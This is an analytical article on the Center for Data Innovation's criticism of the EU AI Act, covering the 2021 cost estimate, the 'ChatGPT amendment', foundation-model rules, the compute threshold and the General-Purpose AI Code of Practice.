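# The Center for Data Innovation on the EU AI Act, foundation models and the general-purpose AI Code of Practice

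## The Center and its first objections to the AI Act, 2022 to mid-2023

The Center for Data Innovation is a think tank that studies data and artificial intelligence policy. It is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit research institute in Washington that, by its own account, dates from 2006. Daniel Castro heads the Center, which has staff in Washington, London and Brussels, according to its *About the Center* page. Since 2021 its analysts have criticised the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The analysts mainly argue that the EU should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the underlying technology.

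The Center has had analysts in Brussels for some years. Bruegel's *External speakers* page lists Eline Chivot as one of them. Benjamin Mueller wrote or co-wrote the Center's 2021 papers on the Act, and Patrick Grady, also in Brussels, wrote much of its European commentary in early 2023. According to his ITIF profile, *Patrick Grady*, he has since become Head of European Tech at the parent organisation and has also run the technology practice of a Brussels public affairs consultancy.

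ITIF is funded by corporations, foundations and individuals. Meyer (2023), in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act*, a newsletter for Fortune, described it as funded by Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple. ITIF's donor list, *Our Supporters*, includes all five (Google through its parent, Alphabet) among those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. It also includes Anthropic, Nvidia and many firms that don't sell AI models, such as Pfizer and Walmart. The list doesn't give individual amounts and covers only one recent year, so it doesn't show who gave how much in 2022 or 2023. Still, several of these donors build the models that the Act came to regulate, which is a good reason to read the Center's claims alongside the legal text.

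### The law under negotiation

Under the AI Act, a provider's duties depend mostly on what its system is for. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. A system is high-risk if it belongs to a product that EU safety law already covers, or if it serves a purpose in one of eight areas listed in an annex, including hiring, education, policing and migration. Chatbots and similar systems come with lighter duties, mainly to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. Most other software that uses AI comes with almost no duties.

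Most of the law's requirements therefore apply to the high-risk tier. Mueller's report for the Center, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), described the draft's requirements for providers of high-risk systems. Providers would have to train on representative data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and run a quality management system. Before selling a system, they would have to complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the rules, and register it in an EU database. They would also have to monitor it once it was on the market.

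The Commission's draft barely addressed models without a fixed purpose. It attached duties to particular uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants. A large language model can rank applicants, but it can also translate a menu, and it has no particular purpose until somebody builds it into a product. Mozilla (2022) noted in a brief that general-purpose AI was not part of the original proposal. Its policy staff argued that the draft would place the duties on either the original developer or the firm adapting the model, when the two should share them.

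A Commission proposal becomes law only after Parliament and the Council, which represents member state governments, agree on the same text. Each first settles its own version. The Council often adopts a "general approach", a statement of its position that Brookings (2022) describes as a way to speed up the procedure. Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in closed sessions called trilogues to produce a common version. Boine and Rolnick (2023) explain in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* that this version then goes back for a final vote. The Council finished its version in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, so the Center's papers of early 2023 came out while members of the European Parliament (MEPs) could still change Parliament's version.

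### The 2021 cost estimate

The Center's first widely reported claim about the Act came in a 2021 press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*. In it, Mueller added that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent and that a smaller firm with a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. The figures drew on a study by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank that had worked on costs for the Commission. CEPS researchers objected to how the Center had used their work. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), they explained that their estimate of 17 percent in extra costs applied only to high-risk systems, which they assumed were 10 percent of the total, and applied in full only to firms that did not already meet any of the requirements. The Center had apparently applied it to all AI investment. Mueller told Tech Monitor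 that the 10 percent share was arbitrary and that sectors making up as much as 35 percent of the European economy were exposed. He had a point about the 10 percent, which CEPS itself called an assumption open to challenge. But on the simplest arithmetic, even a 35 percent share would reduce the €31 billion to about €11 billion, and a 10 percent share would reduce it to about €3 billion.

### General-purpose AI and smartphones, 2022

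Governments took up general-purpose AI well before ChatGPT appeared. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed wording that would have largely exempted the providers of such systems. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told the New Statesman that this "dumped all the effort and liability on small downstream deployers", who could not see inside the model or fix it. France chaired the Council next and reversed this approach. Its text of May 2022, which Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reproduces in part, covered general-purpose systems that "may be used as high risk AI systems" and gave their providers some of the high-risk duties.

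The Center held a webinar on the French proposal that September. According to the announcement, ITIF's *Should the EU Regulate General-Purpose AI Systems?* (2022), supporters thought the proposal was the only way to make later high-risk applications safe, while opponents thought it would cover many systems not intended for high-risk use. According to *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the panellists generally found the French definition too broad and vague but wanted different remedies. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, suggested classifying systems by use, which is close to the Center's own view. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the MEP Axel Voss, worried that contributors to an open-source model would become legally responsible for whatever it did. Andrea Miotti of the AI company Conjecture thought the law should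 borrow a term that researchers already used, such as "foundation models", which Parliament adopted the following year.

In December 2022 the Council of the EU agreed on a compromise that would apply some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. The Commission would first have to carry out a consultation and an impact assessment, then set out in a separate implementing act how the requirements would apply. The Council's announcement, *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), also described an extra filter meant to keep systems unlikely to cause serious harm out of the high-risk tier.

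That same month the Center raised a narrower problem involving product safety law. Its *AI Act's High-Risk Obligations Unintentionally Apply to Smartphones and IoT Devices* (2022) pointed out that the draft tied high-risk status to existing rules on conformity assessment, including the EU directive on radio equipment, which covers anything with WiFi or Bluetooth. On the Center's reading, a phone could become a high-risk AI product because of checks meant to prevent radio interference. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022) summarised the analysis and noted that the Center had proposed specific edits to Article 6, the provision at fault.

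The Center had read the draft carefully, and lawyers were still arguing after the Act's adoption about when AI in connected devices counts as high-risk. Inside Privacy's *When Is a Safety Component of Radio Equipment a High-Risk AI System* gives smartphones with AI-driven emergency calling and drones that avoid obstacles as examples. That later argument is about components with a safety function, however, while the Center's complaint was about products whose AI has no such function.

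### The technology-neutrality report

The Center's broader objection was to the Act's definition of AI. It had made a version of this case in December 2021, when Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued in *More Than Meets The AI* that the definition was so sweeping that it would regulate a broad array of software. Grady returned to the objection in *The AI Act Should Be Technology-Neutral*, a report the Center published on 31 January 2023. Technology neutrality is the principle that law should not favour or penalise a technology as such. Grady argued that the Act violated this principle because it would impose new duties on software for counting as AI, even where the software posed no new risk.

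He started with the breadth of the Commission's wording. The 2021 draft defined an AI system as software made with any technique on an attached list. Grady (2023), in *EU Finally Moving Forward with Machine Learning Act*, pointed out that the list included logic-based methods, statistics, search and optimisation as well as machine learning, in which a program builds its own model from data. He concluded that the definition covered most software, and the Center's press release, ITIF's *AI Act Should Be Tech-Neutral to Avoid Slowing Innovation* (2023), gave linear regression and the statistical functions of spreadsheets as examples.

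He was right about the breadth. Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission's powers* reported in July 2022 that several member states also found an intermediate version "too broad and ambiguous". But even under a broad definition, a spreadsheet would have faced the heavy duties only if someone supplied it for a purpose such as screening job applicants. The Council had also narrowed the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches nearly two months before the report came out.

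The argument depends on the next premise, that only "uninterpretable" machine learning, whose workings people cannot follow, raises problems that other software does not. Grady wrote in January that worries about transparency, autonomy and responsibility are "only pertinent to ML". This is partly right. An auditor can read a handwritten rule and say why it rejected an applicant, but often cannot do the same for a neural network with billions of parameters. Yet the people affected by a decision may not care much about the difference. Grady himself gave a counterexample in ITIF's spring 2023 podcast *'Regulation by Outrage' Is a Detriment to Emerging Technologies*. Discussing public scandals over automated decisions, including a Dutch case and an Australian one about benefits, he observed that many involved "just a simple spreadsheet" with weights that people had chosen. He concluded that rules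 about AI would let those people escape blame, but the scandals also show that simple, readable software can do the kind of damage that the high-risk tier exists to prevent.

Grady concluded from the two premises that the law should cover only uninterpretable machine learning. The Center proposed a definition limited to systems that use machine learning and work from "parameters unknown to the provider or user". The wording fits this idea poorly. The developer of a neural network knows all its parameters, in the sense that it has them on file, but can't explain how they produce a given answer. Taken literally, the test depends on whether the parameters are secret. A simple credit-scoring formula fitted by machine learning would count if the vendor hid the coefficients from the bank using it, while a huge network whose parameters anyone could download might not.

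"Neutrality" may also be the wrong name for what the Center wanted. In EU law the principle goes back to the telecommunications rules of 2002, which required regulators not to favour one kind of network over another. Under that principle, a neutral rule covers technologies according to what they do, regardless of how they work. The Commission said its own definition of AI aimed to be as technology-neutral as possible, and *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), from CERRE, another Brussels think tank, also treats the Act's original definition as neutral. Grady was instead comparing software that counts as AI with software that does not. He allowed that lawmakers may treat technologies differently where the risks differ, so his position is consistent. But his remedy would have singled out one family of techniques. If two hiring programs rejected the same candidate for the same bad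 reason, the Act could cover only the one using machine learning. Grady was in effect arguing for technology-specific law, and his case would have been clearer if he had said so.

The adopted definition gave the Center part of what it had asked for. Article 3 of the Act covers machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The list of techniques is gone, and software that only executes rules written by people is excluded. But the definition does not require machine learning, let alone uninterpretable machine learning. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret "machine" broadly enough to include quantum computers and biological systems that can compute. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems*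 (2025) found that expert systems may be in scope while long-established statistical methods may be out, and that the reasoning "is not clear". Spreadsheets and regression lines therefore have a good chance of falling outside the definition, as Grady wanted, but firms that sell borderline products did not get a clear rule.

The press release for the neutrality report wrongly stated that conformity assessments alone might cost up to €400,000. This repeated the 2021 figure, which CEPS had explained probably combined up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system from nothing with €71,400 a year to maintain it. The total was a maximum for a firm that had no such system.

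### The "ChatGPT amendment"

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, while Parliament was still working on its version of the Act. On 13 February 2023 the Center published a post by Grady, *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU is Regulating by Outrage*. He wrote that MEPs were considering a proposal to put AI systems that generate complex text into a new high-risk category "despite their low risk". He named five products that it would catch besides ChatGPT:

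- Grammarly, which corrects and predicts text
- Prose Media, for marketing copy
- Speechmate, for writing speeches
- GitHub Copilot, which generates code
- Bloomberg's Brief Analyzer, a summarising tool for litigators

Grady did not deny that chatbots could spread misinformation or toxic content, but he thought sectoral law should deal with it. He pointed to the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires online platforms and search engines to act against harmful content. That law, however, mainly covers companies that carry or index what other people write, and a chatbot writes its own text. The law could apply to a false article once somebody posted it on a social network, but it was much less clear what it required of the company whose model had produced the article.

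Grady's post does not quote the amendment. In *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*, Aleksandr Tiulkanov (2023), who writes a newsletter on AI regulation, identified two proposals as the likely source because they matched a report by the Euractiv journalist Luca Bertuzzi. Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who were leading Parliament's work on the Act, had each put forward one of the proposals with colleagues. Both covered systems that use limited human input to generate complex text, such as news articles, novels and scientific articles, that would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". Tudorache's version exempted systems used exclusively for content that a human reviews and for which someone in the EU is liable or holds editorial responsibility. Benifei's exempted content that was part of an evidently artistic, creative or fictional work.

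Tiulkanov was right on the main point. Neither proposal made chatbots high-risk as such, and Grady left out both the condition about false appearance and the exceptions. One of his examples of harmless use, a chatbot writing fiction for part of a novel, comes close to the exception in Benifei's text. He repeated the mistake in the podcast, where he claimed that the amendment would treat a birthday card written with ChatGPT and a reply to an asylum application as equally risky. The amendment applied to "complex text", which would hardly include a birthday card.

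But Tiulkanov also went too far when he called ChatGPT, Grammarly and similar tools "obviously out of scope". He reasoned that users know they are talking to a machine and review its output. The proposals refer to how the text appears to "a person", who could equally be someone who reads it later. The exception in Tudorache's version required that the system be used *exclusively* for reviewed content, which the maker of a general chatbot cannot guarantee. Benifei's version had no exception for human review.

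Judging by Grady's short descriptions, three of the five products he names look safe under either text. Grammarly mostly works on what a person has already written, Copilot produces code, and the litigators using Bloomberg's tool know that a machine made the summary. Prose Media and Speechmate are less clearly safe, because audiences would normally assume a person wrote a speech or an advertisement. ChatGPT itself could be argued either way. The post would have been fairer if it had objected that the texts' scope was uncertain, which was a reasonable complaint.

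Grady and Tiulkanov both objected that the two proposals placed text generators under a new heading called "Other applications". Grady took the label as a sign of how improvised the idea was. The Commission could add new high-risk uses only within areas already on the list, and Tiulkanov worried that an area called "other" would let it add nearly anything without going back to Parliament and the Council.

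Grady predicted in the podcast that the amendment would probably not survive, and the high-risk list in the final Act has no such entry. Article 50 includes part of the idea in a milder form. Those who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Tudorache's version contained nearly the same exception.

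Grady concluded from the episode that other regulators should write technology-neutral rules, modelled on non-discrimination law, and aim them at the sectors where people use the technology. His host, ITIF's president Rob Atkinson, went further and asked why Brussels should tell national governments to avoid biased algorithms at all. Grady did not go that far, and defended common minimum standards as insurance against what later governments might do.

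In March 2023 the British government proposed that existing regulators apply a set of shared principles to AI within their own fields, with no new AI statute. Grady and Kir Nuthi praised this light-touch approach in *The EU Should Learn From How the UK Regulates AI to Stay Competitive*, which the Center published on 21 April, and contrasted it with AI Act rules they considered burdensome. In June the European Parliament instead adopted a position that added separate duties for providers of foundation models, regardless of how the models were used.

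## The dispute over foundation models and the final Act, June 2023 to 2024

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Article 28b of that version set new duties for providers of foundation models. The draft defined a foundation model as one trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. The Center and three of the EU's largest governments objected to Article 28b that autumn, and the final Act kept only parts of it.

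### Parliament's Article 28b

Under the draft, which is on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, a provider had to do the following before releasing a foundation model:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained
- check its training data for bias and its sources for suitability
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and test for them
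- limit energy use, once technical standards for this existed
- write technical documentation and instructions for firms building on the model
- run a quality management system
- register the model in an EU database

The provider also had to keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years after release. A paragraph that reused the phrase "complex text" from the "ChatGPT amendment" imposed extra duties on providers of generative models. They had to tell people that they were dealing with a machine, build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. Article 28b applied to models of any size and expressly covered those released under open-source licences.

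In *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (2023), Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford University estimated how far ten leading providers already met the draft. They scored each provider from 0 to 4 on the 12 of 22 requirements they could judge from public information. According to Tech Brew (2023), BLOOM, a free multilingual language model, came first with 36 points out of 48, against 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA. Open models generally did better on disclosing data and computing power, while closed models did better on deployment because a company that hosts its own model can watch and limit what customers do with it. The researchers thought compliance was within reach, but acknowledged that their scores understated the difficulty because they had left out some of the most substantive duties.

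### France, Germany and Italy stall the talks

In *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (2023), Kohn and van Neerven recount that after the trilogue of 24 October, negotiators seemed likely to adopt a tiered approach instead of a single set of duties for every foundation model. Spain, which then chaired the Council, circulated a draft on 5 November. Under this draft, every provider would document its models and show that it respected copyright law, and providers of the most powerful models would also assess systemic risks and face audits. Four days later, in a Council working group, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which both develop such models, feared that binding rules would disadvantage them against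 American and Chinese competitors.

On 18 November, Italy, France and Germany circulated their alternative, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). It proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to write a model card, a short document describing its model's size, intended use and limits, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, though the EU could introduce them later if developers repeatedly broke the code and did not correct the problem. The governments also opposed two tiers and argued that the risks lie in the application of AI systems "rather than in the technology itself".

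Benifei, who was negotiating for Parliament, had said on 15 November that negotiators might unblock the talks by leaving these rules to later implementing acts, but that this was "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise that replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and, as the three governments wanted, required model cards from every provider. But it kept the second tier that they opposed, with extra duties for models posing systemic risk. The Commission would initially measure that risk by computing power.

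### Prabhakar's post on open source

The Center published its own criticism that month in Aswin Prabhakar's *The EU AI Act Is a Cautionary Tale in Open-Source AI Regulation*. Prabhakar argued that Article 28b would impose the same stringent requirements on open models as on closed ones, and that open projects could not realistically meet them. His main example was BLOOM, developed by a consortium of 1,000 researchers, mostly academics. He argued that the researchers themselves would be obliged to maintain ten years of documentation.

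The draft put the duty on the model's provider, which in EU product law means the person or body that releases a product under its own name, so the duty would not have fallen on 1,000 people individually. Still, it was reasonable to ask who the provider of a loose consortium is. The European Commission first answered this officially in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), under which the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the case.

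Prabhakar also thought the draft "seems to imply" that providers must hire outside specialists to audit their models, which he considered a needless expense for open models because any expert can already examine them. The draft called for appropriate methods "such as with the involvement of independent experts", which made outside review an example rather than a requirement. He was right that openness makes such a review cheaper, but someone still has to carry it out, and an open model may not have been tested for a particular danger.

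He then argued from the Stanford study that, because open models scored better on disclosure and worse on deployment, policymakers should hold those who deploy the models accountable and "regulate specific high-risk AI applications, not the underlying AI models". The study doesn't support that conclusion. Bommasani and colleagues recommended stronger deployment requirements for the companies that bring foundation models to market, in addition to the disclosure duties. On 1 December, their research centre, Stanford CRFM (2023), called it "myopic" to place all the burdens on application developers and proposed two tiers of duties for model providers. BLOOM's first place is also awkward for Prabhakar, who had chosen it to show that the rules were impractical.

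His conclusion closely matches the three governments' view that risk lies in applications, but he didn't mention their paper, and there is no sign that the Center endorsed it. The two positions differ in practice, because the governments would have made model cards compulsory for every foundation model, including open ones. Prabhakar was also attacking Parliament's June text after the negotiators had turned to a tiered approach.

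### The case for regulating models

In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) gave an economic reason for regulating the models themselves. If a model has a fault, its developer can fix it once, while the firms that build on the model would have to fix it in every product. Hacker considered the developer of a foundation model the "least-cost avoider", economists' term for the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply.

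This argument is convincing for faults that originate in the model, such as weak security or training data that leads it to rate women's job applications lower. Firms downstream often can't see or repair such faults. The argument is less convincing where the harm comes from how someone uses the model, for instance when an employer lets it reject applicants with no human check. It therefore supports regulating models as well as applications.

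The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* made a similar case against the three governments' paper. It pointed out that developers were already publishing model cards, which rest on the developers' own assessments, and that companies can leave codes of conduct whenever they like, as X (formerly Twitter) had left the EU's code on disinformation. That objection applies less well to a card that the law makes mandatory, but the governments' plan had no penalties at the start.

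Hacker added that compliance would cost only about 1 percent of the cost of developing a fairly advanced model. He cited *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules than those then under negotiation. The paper estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b for models trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. At the lower end, it allowed about €360,000 for five extra staff to run internal tests for three months, €100,000 for outside evaluation, and another €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total of roughly €820,000 was 1.34 percent of the investment in such a model. For the largest models, the share was 0.07 percent.

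These percentages are small partly because the investment figure is so large. The study puts the investment for its smallest model at €61 million, of which €41 million is staff costs, based on half of what OpenAI spent on staff in 2022. BLOOM is smaller than any model in the study, and academics did most of the work on it. Scaling the study's hardware and energy costs down to BLOOM's size and leaving out wages reduces the investment to about €7.5 million, and the same €820,000 would be around 11 percent of that. Hacker's figure is therefore plausible for well-funded companies, but it doesn't address Prabhakar's worry about research consortia.

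Hacker recommended a ban on the open release of "quite highly-performing" models because, he argued, people can easily remove the safety measures from a model once they have downloaded it. He gave 10^23 operations as an example of the scale he meant, and BLOOM is above that level.

### The December deal and ITIF's call to "hit pause"

The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after talks that *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes as a 36-hour marathon. The deal has two tiers. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.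 The three governments got far lighter duties for ordinary models than Parliament had wanted. They lost on the second tier and on sanctions, since the Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

ITIF (2023) responded the same day with a statement from Castro, who is also its vice president. He said that lawmakers "should have hit pause" until they better understood what they were regulating. He thought badly designed law was probably at least as risky as badly designed technology, and that "fixing technology is usually much easier than fixing bad laws".

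The last claim is doubtful for the technology that the negotiators had argued about most. A company can update a model it hosts, but it cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Some of the Act's rules are also fairly easy to change, because the Commission can adjust the threshold for systemic risk without new legislation. Castro's argument about the speed of change was stronger. The Commission's 2021 draft had hardly dealt with general-purpose models, and two years later disagreement over them nearly caused the negotiations to fail. But he did not say how long the pause should last, or what lawmakers would need to learn before resuming.

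### Castro's analysis of the final text

Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed on 21 May. Also in March, the Center published *The EU's AI Act Creates Regulatory Complexity for Open-Source AI*, in which Castro argued that the Act's exemptions were so limited that it would still significantly affect open-source projects.

Castro correctly noted that open-source systems get no exception from the bans or the high-risk rules. But the exemption for AI systems is narrower than he suggested. As Osborne (2025) explains in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, it also excludes systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots and image generators. For general-purpose models, the exemption is wider than he suggested. He mentioned that open-source providers don't have to supply technical documentation to the authorities,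 but not that they are also excused from supplying it to firms that build on their models. He was right that they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, and that they lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

Castro warned that a company would lose the exemption if it sold technical support or covered its costs with targeted advertising. Recital 103, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions paid technical support as a form of monetisation, which rules out the exemption. In later guidelines, the European Commission read the recital more generously, allowing a provider to sell optional support or a premium version alongside the free one. The provider still loses the exemption if users have to buy support to get access, or if the licence is free for academics but not for businesses. Advertising counts as monetisation where the provider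 offers the model only on its own site. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so Castro's warning now applies to fewer companies than it seemed to in 2024.

The Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Castro saw a loophole in which academics could release a model under an open licence and companies could then use it commercially without the safety rules applying. The limits of the exemption are unclear, as Hacker also found. But a company that builds such a model into a hiring tool must still meet the high-risk rules for that tool, so only the model itself might be exempt. Four months earlier, Prabhakar had called for much the same result, with rules on applications and none on models.

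**The compute threshold.** A model belongs to the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its training takes more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of parameters or users.

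Castro wrote that the tier included any model above 10^25 operations and called this "an arbitrary threshold not based on any specific known risk". He left out the provider's right to rebut the presumption, although his appendix quotes the recital that describes it. A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It has to provide evidence, such as benchmark results, and cannot rely on safeguards it has added to the model. It must also comply with the extra duties while the Commission decides.

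No known danger begins at 10^25 operations. During the negotiations, proposals ranged from 10^21 to 10^26, according to The Future Society, and Hacker wanted 10^24. Counting operations has the advantage that developers, who plan their computing budgets in advance, know which rules will apply before there is a model to test. A better objection is that a fixed number goes out of date. In December 2023 the same study counted two commercial models above 10^25, one of them unconfirmed. Osborne cites a count by the research group Epoch AI that found 25 by February 2025. As training runs grow, the threshold covers more models that are no longer among the most advanced, and the right to rebut becomes more important.

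### BLOOM under the draft and the final Act

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its developers trained it on about 366 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. For large language models of this kind, the European Commission estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens:

6 × (1.76 × 10^11) × (3.66 × 10^11) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 operations

That is about 1/26 of the threshold for systemic risk, but above 10^23, the level at which the Commission generally treats a model that produces text as general-purpose.

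BLOOM's makers might still have no duties under the final Act, which applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The Commission first proposed a threshold lower than 10^23. It raised the threshold because some of its examples were models that academics and nonprofits had trained purely for research, which it did not think typical of what the Act should cover. BLOOM resembles those models, but its licence allows commercial use and a company, Hugging Face, helped create it, so whether the duties apply is open to argument.

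If the Act does apply, much depends on whether BLOOM's licence counts as open-source. The licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, but it prohibits a list of uses, including medical advice and predicting whether someone will commit a crime, and requires users to pass on these restrictions. Under the Commission's guidelines, an open-source licence must generally permit use for any purpose. A licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires large users to get a separate licence, and BLOOM's does neither. The guidelines also allow restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and non-discriminatory. The clause on predicting crime fits that description well. The clause requiring users to disclose that a text is machine-generated fits less clearly, because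 it applies even in harmless contexts. The licence probably qualifies, but the Commission could reasonably decide otherwise.

The table assumes that BLOOM falls within the Act's scope.

| Duty | June 2023 draft | Final Act, licence qualifies | Final Act, licence fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce foreseeable risks | Yes | No | No |
| Check training data for bias | Yes | No | No |
| Test performance, safety and security | Yes | No | No |
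| Quality management and EU registration | Yes | No | No |
| Safeguards against illegal output | Yes | No | No |
| Technical documentation | Yes, for ten years | No | Yes |
| Information for firms building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | No separate duty | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training data | Copyrighted material | All content | All content |

If the licence qualifies, BLOOM's provider would therefore be exempt from the documentation duty that worried Prabhakar, but would still have duties on copyright and training data. Because BLOOM came out in 2022, the provider would have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not expect providers of such older models to retrain them, or to recover information about training data where that would be disproportionately difficult, but providers must disclose and justify any gaps in that information.

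## Advice to the AI Office and the Code of Practice, 2024 to 2025

The AI Act states the duties of model providers in general terms. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to have a copyright policy but doesn't specify its contents. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk but doesn't prescribe a method. The Act left such details to a Code of Practice and put the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, in charge of organising it. The Center sent the AI Office its advice in September 2024, about two months before the Code's first draft.

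### What the Code is for

Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company has to meet Articles 53 and 55 either way. Signatories can show that they comply by following the Code's measures. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance by other means. However, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

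Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers, rightsholders and civil society groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, an entry in a database of AI laws, dates the first draft to 14 November 2024. The second draft followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The experts missed the Act's 2 May deadline and delivered the final text on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began to apply.

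The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, but it contains 32 of the Code's 40 measures. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure that starts with a written framework, in which the company explains how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The company then identifies each model's possible systemic risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm could be, and compares the result with its own criteria, leaving a safety margin. If the risks are too high, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before going ahead. In most cases it must also let qualified outsiders test the model, and it normally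 sends the AI Office a full report by the time of release.

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the two European developers that had feared binding rules in 2023. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either. Google signed but warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the Code could slow the development and use of AI in Europe, which has been the Center's main worry since 2021.

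### The Center's submission

The AI Office's consultation form had a part for each of the four groups that would draft the Code, and a space for general remarks. For every recommendation, it asked for a concrete measure, an indicator of success and a justification. The Center for Data Innovation's *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation 'Future-Proof AI Act'* refers readers from these boxes to several pages of general argument, which contain no indicators. The Center entered "N/A" in the parts on risk mitigation and on companies' internal governance, which covered cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents, among other things.

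The Center made six recommendations, which Ayesha Bhatti summarised on its website in *Comments to the European AI Office on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI Models*. They are broad, so it is easier to tell whether the final Code broadly agrees with them than whether it does what the Center wanted. Agreement isn't evidence that the Center influenced the Code, because many others sent comments and the Act had already settled several of the points.

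### Disclosure by audience

The Center wanted the Code to set different levels of disclosure for different readers. A firm that builds a product on somebody else's model needs to know how the developer trained it, how it performed in tests and where its limits are. The Center thought model cards suited this purpose, but it did not want to require developers to give the public the same detail. It argued that most people lack the expertise to interpret training data, and that publishing the data could expose trade secrets or help people misuse the model. It asked the AI Office to find out what each audience needed and require the minimum.

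The final Code largely follows this pattern. The Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, an online copy of the text, includes a form that marks each item for the AI Office, for national authorities or for firms building on the model. Those firms receive the items marked for them and can ask for more, normally with an answer within 14 days. The authorities get theirs only on request, and the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request. The public gets contact details, and the Code only encourages companies to consider publishing the rest. However, Article 53 of the Act already separated what providers owe the authorities from what they owe other firms, so the drafters had little choice about the basic scheme. The Act also requires a public summary of the training content, regardless of the Code.

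Other groups thought the public was getting too little information. CAIDP, a policy group that took part in the drafting, objected that the third draft required providers to disclose only their contact details. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, made a similar complaint in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* and called for public reporting.

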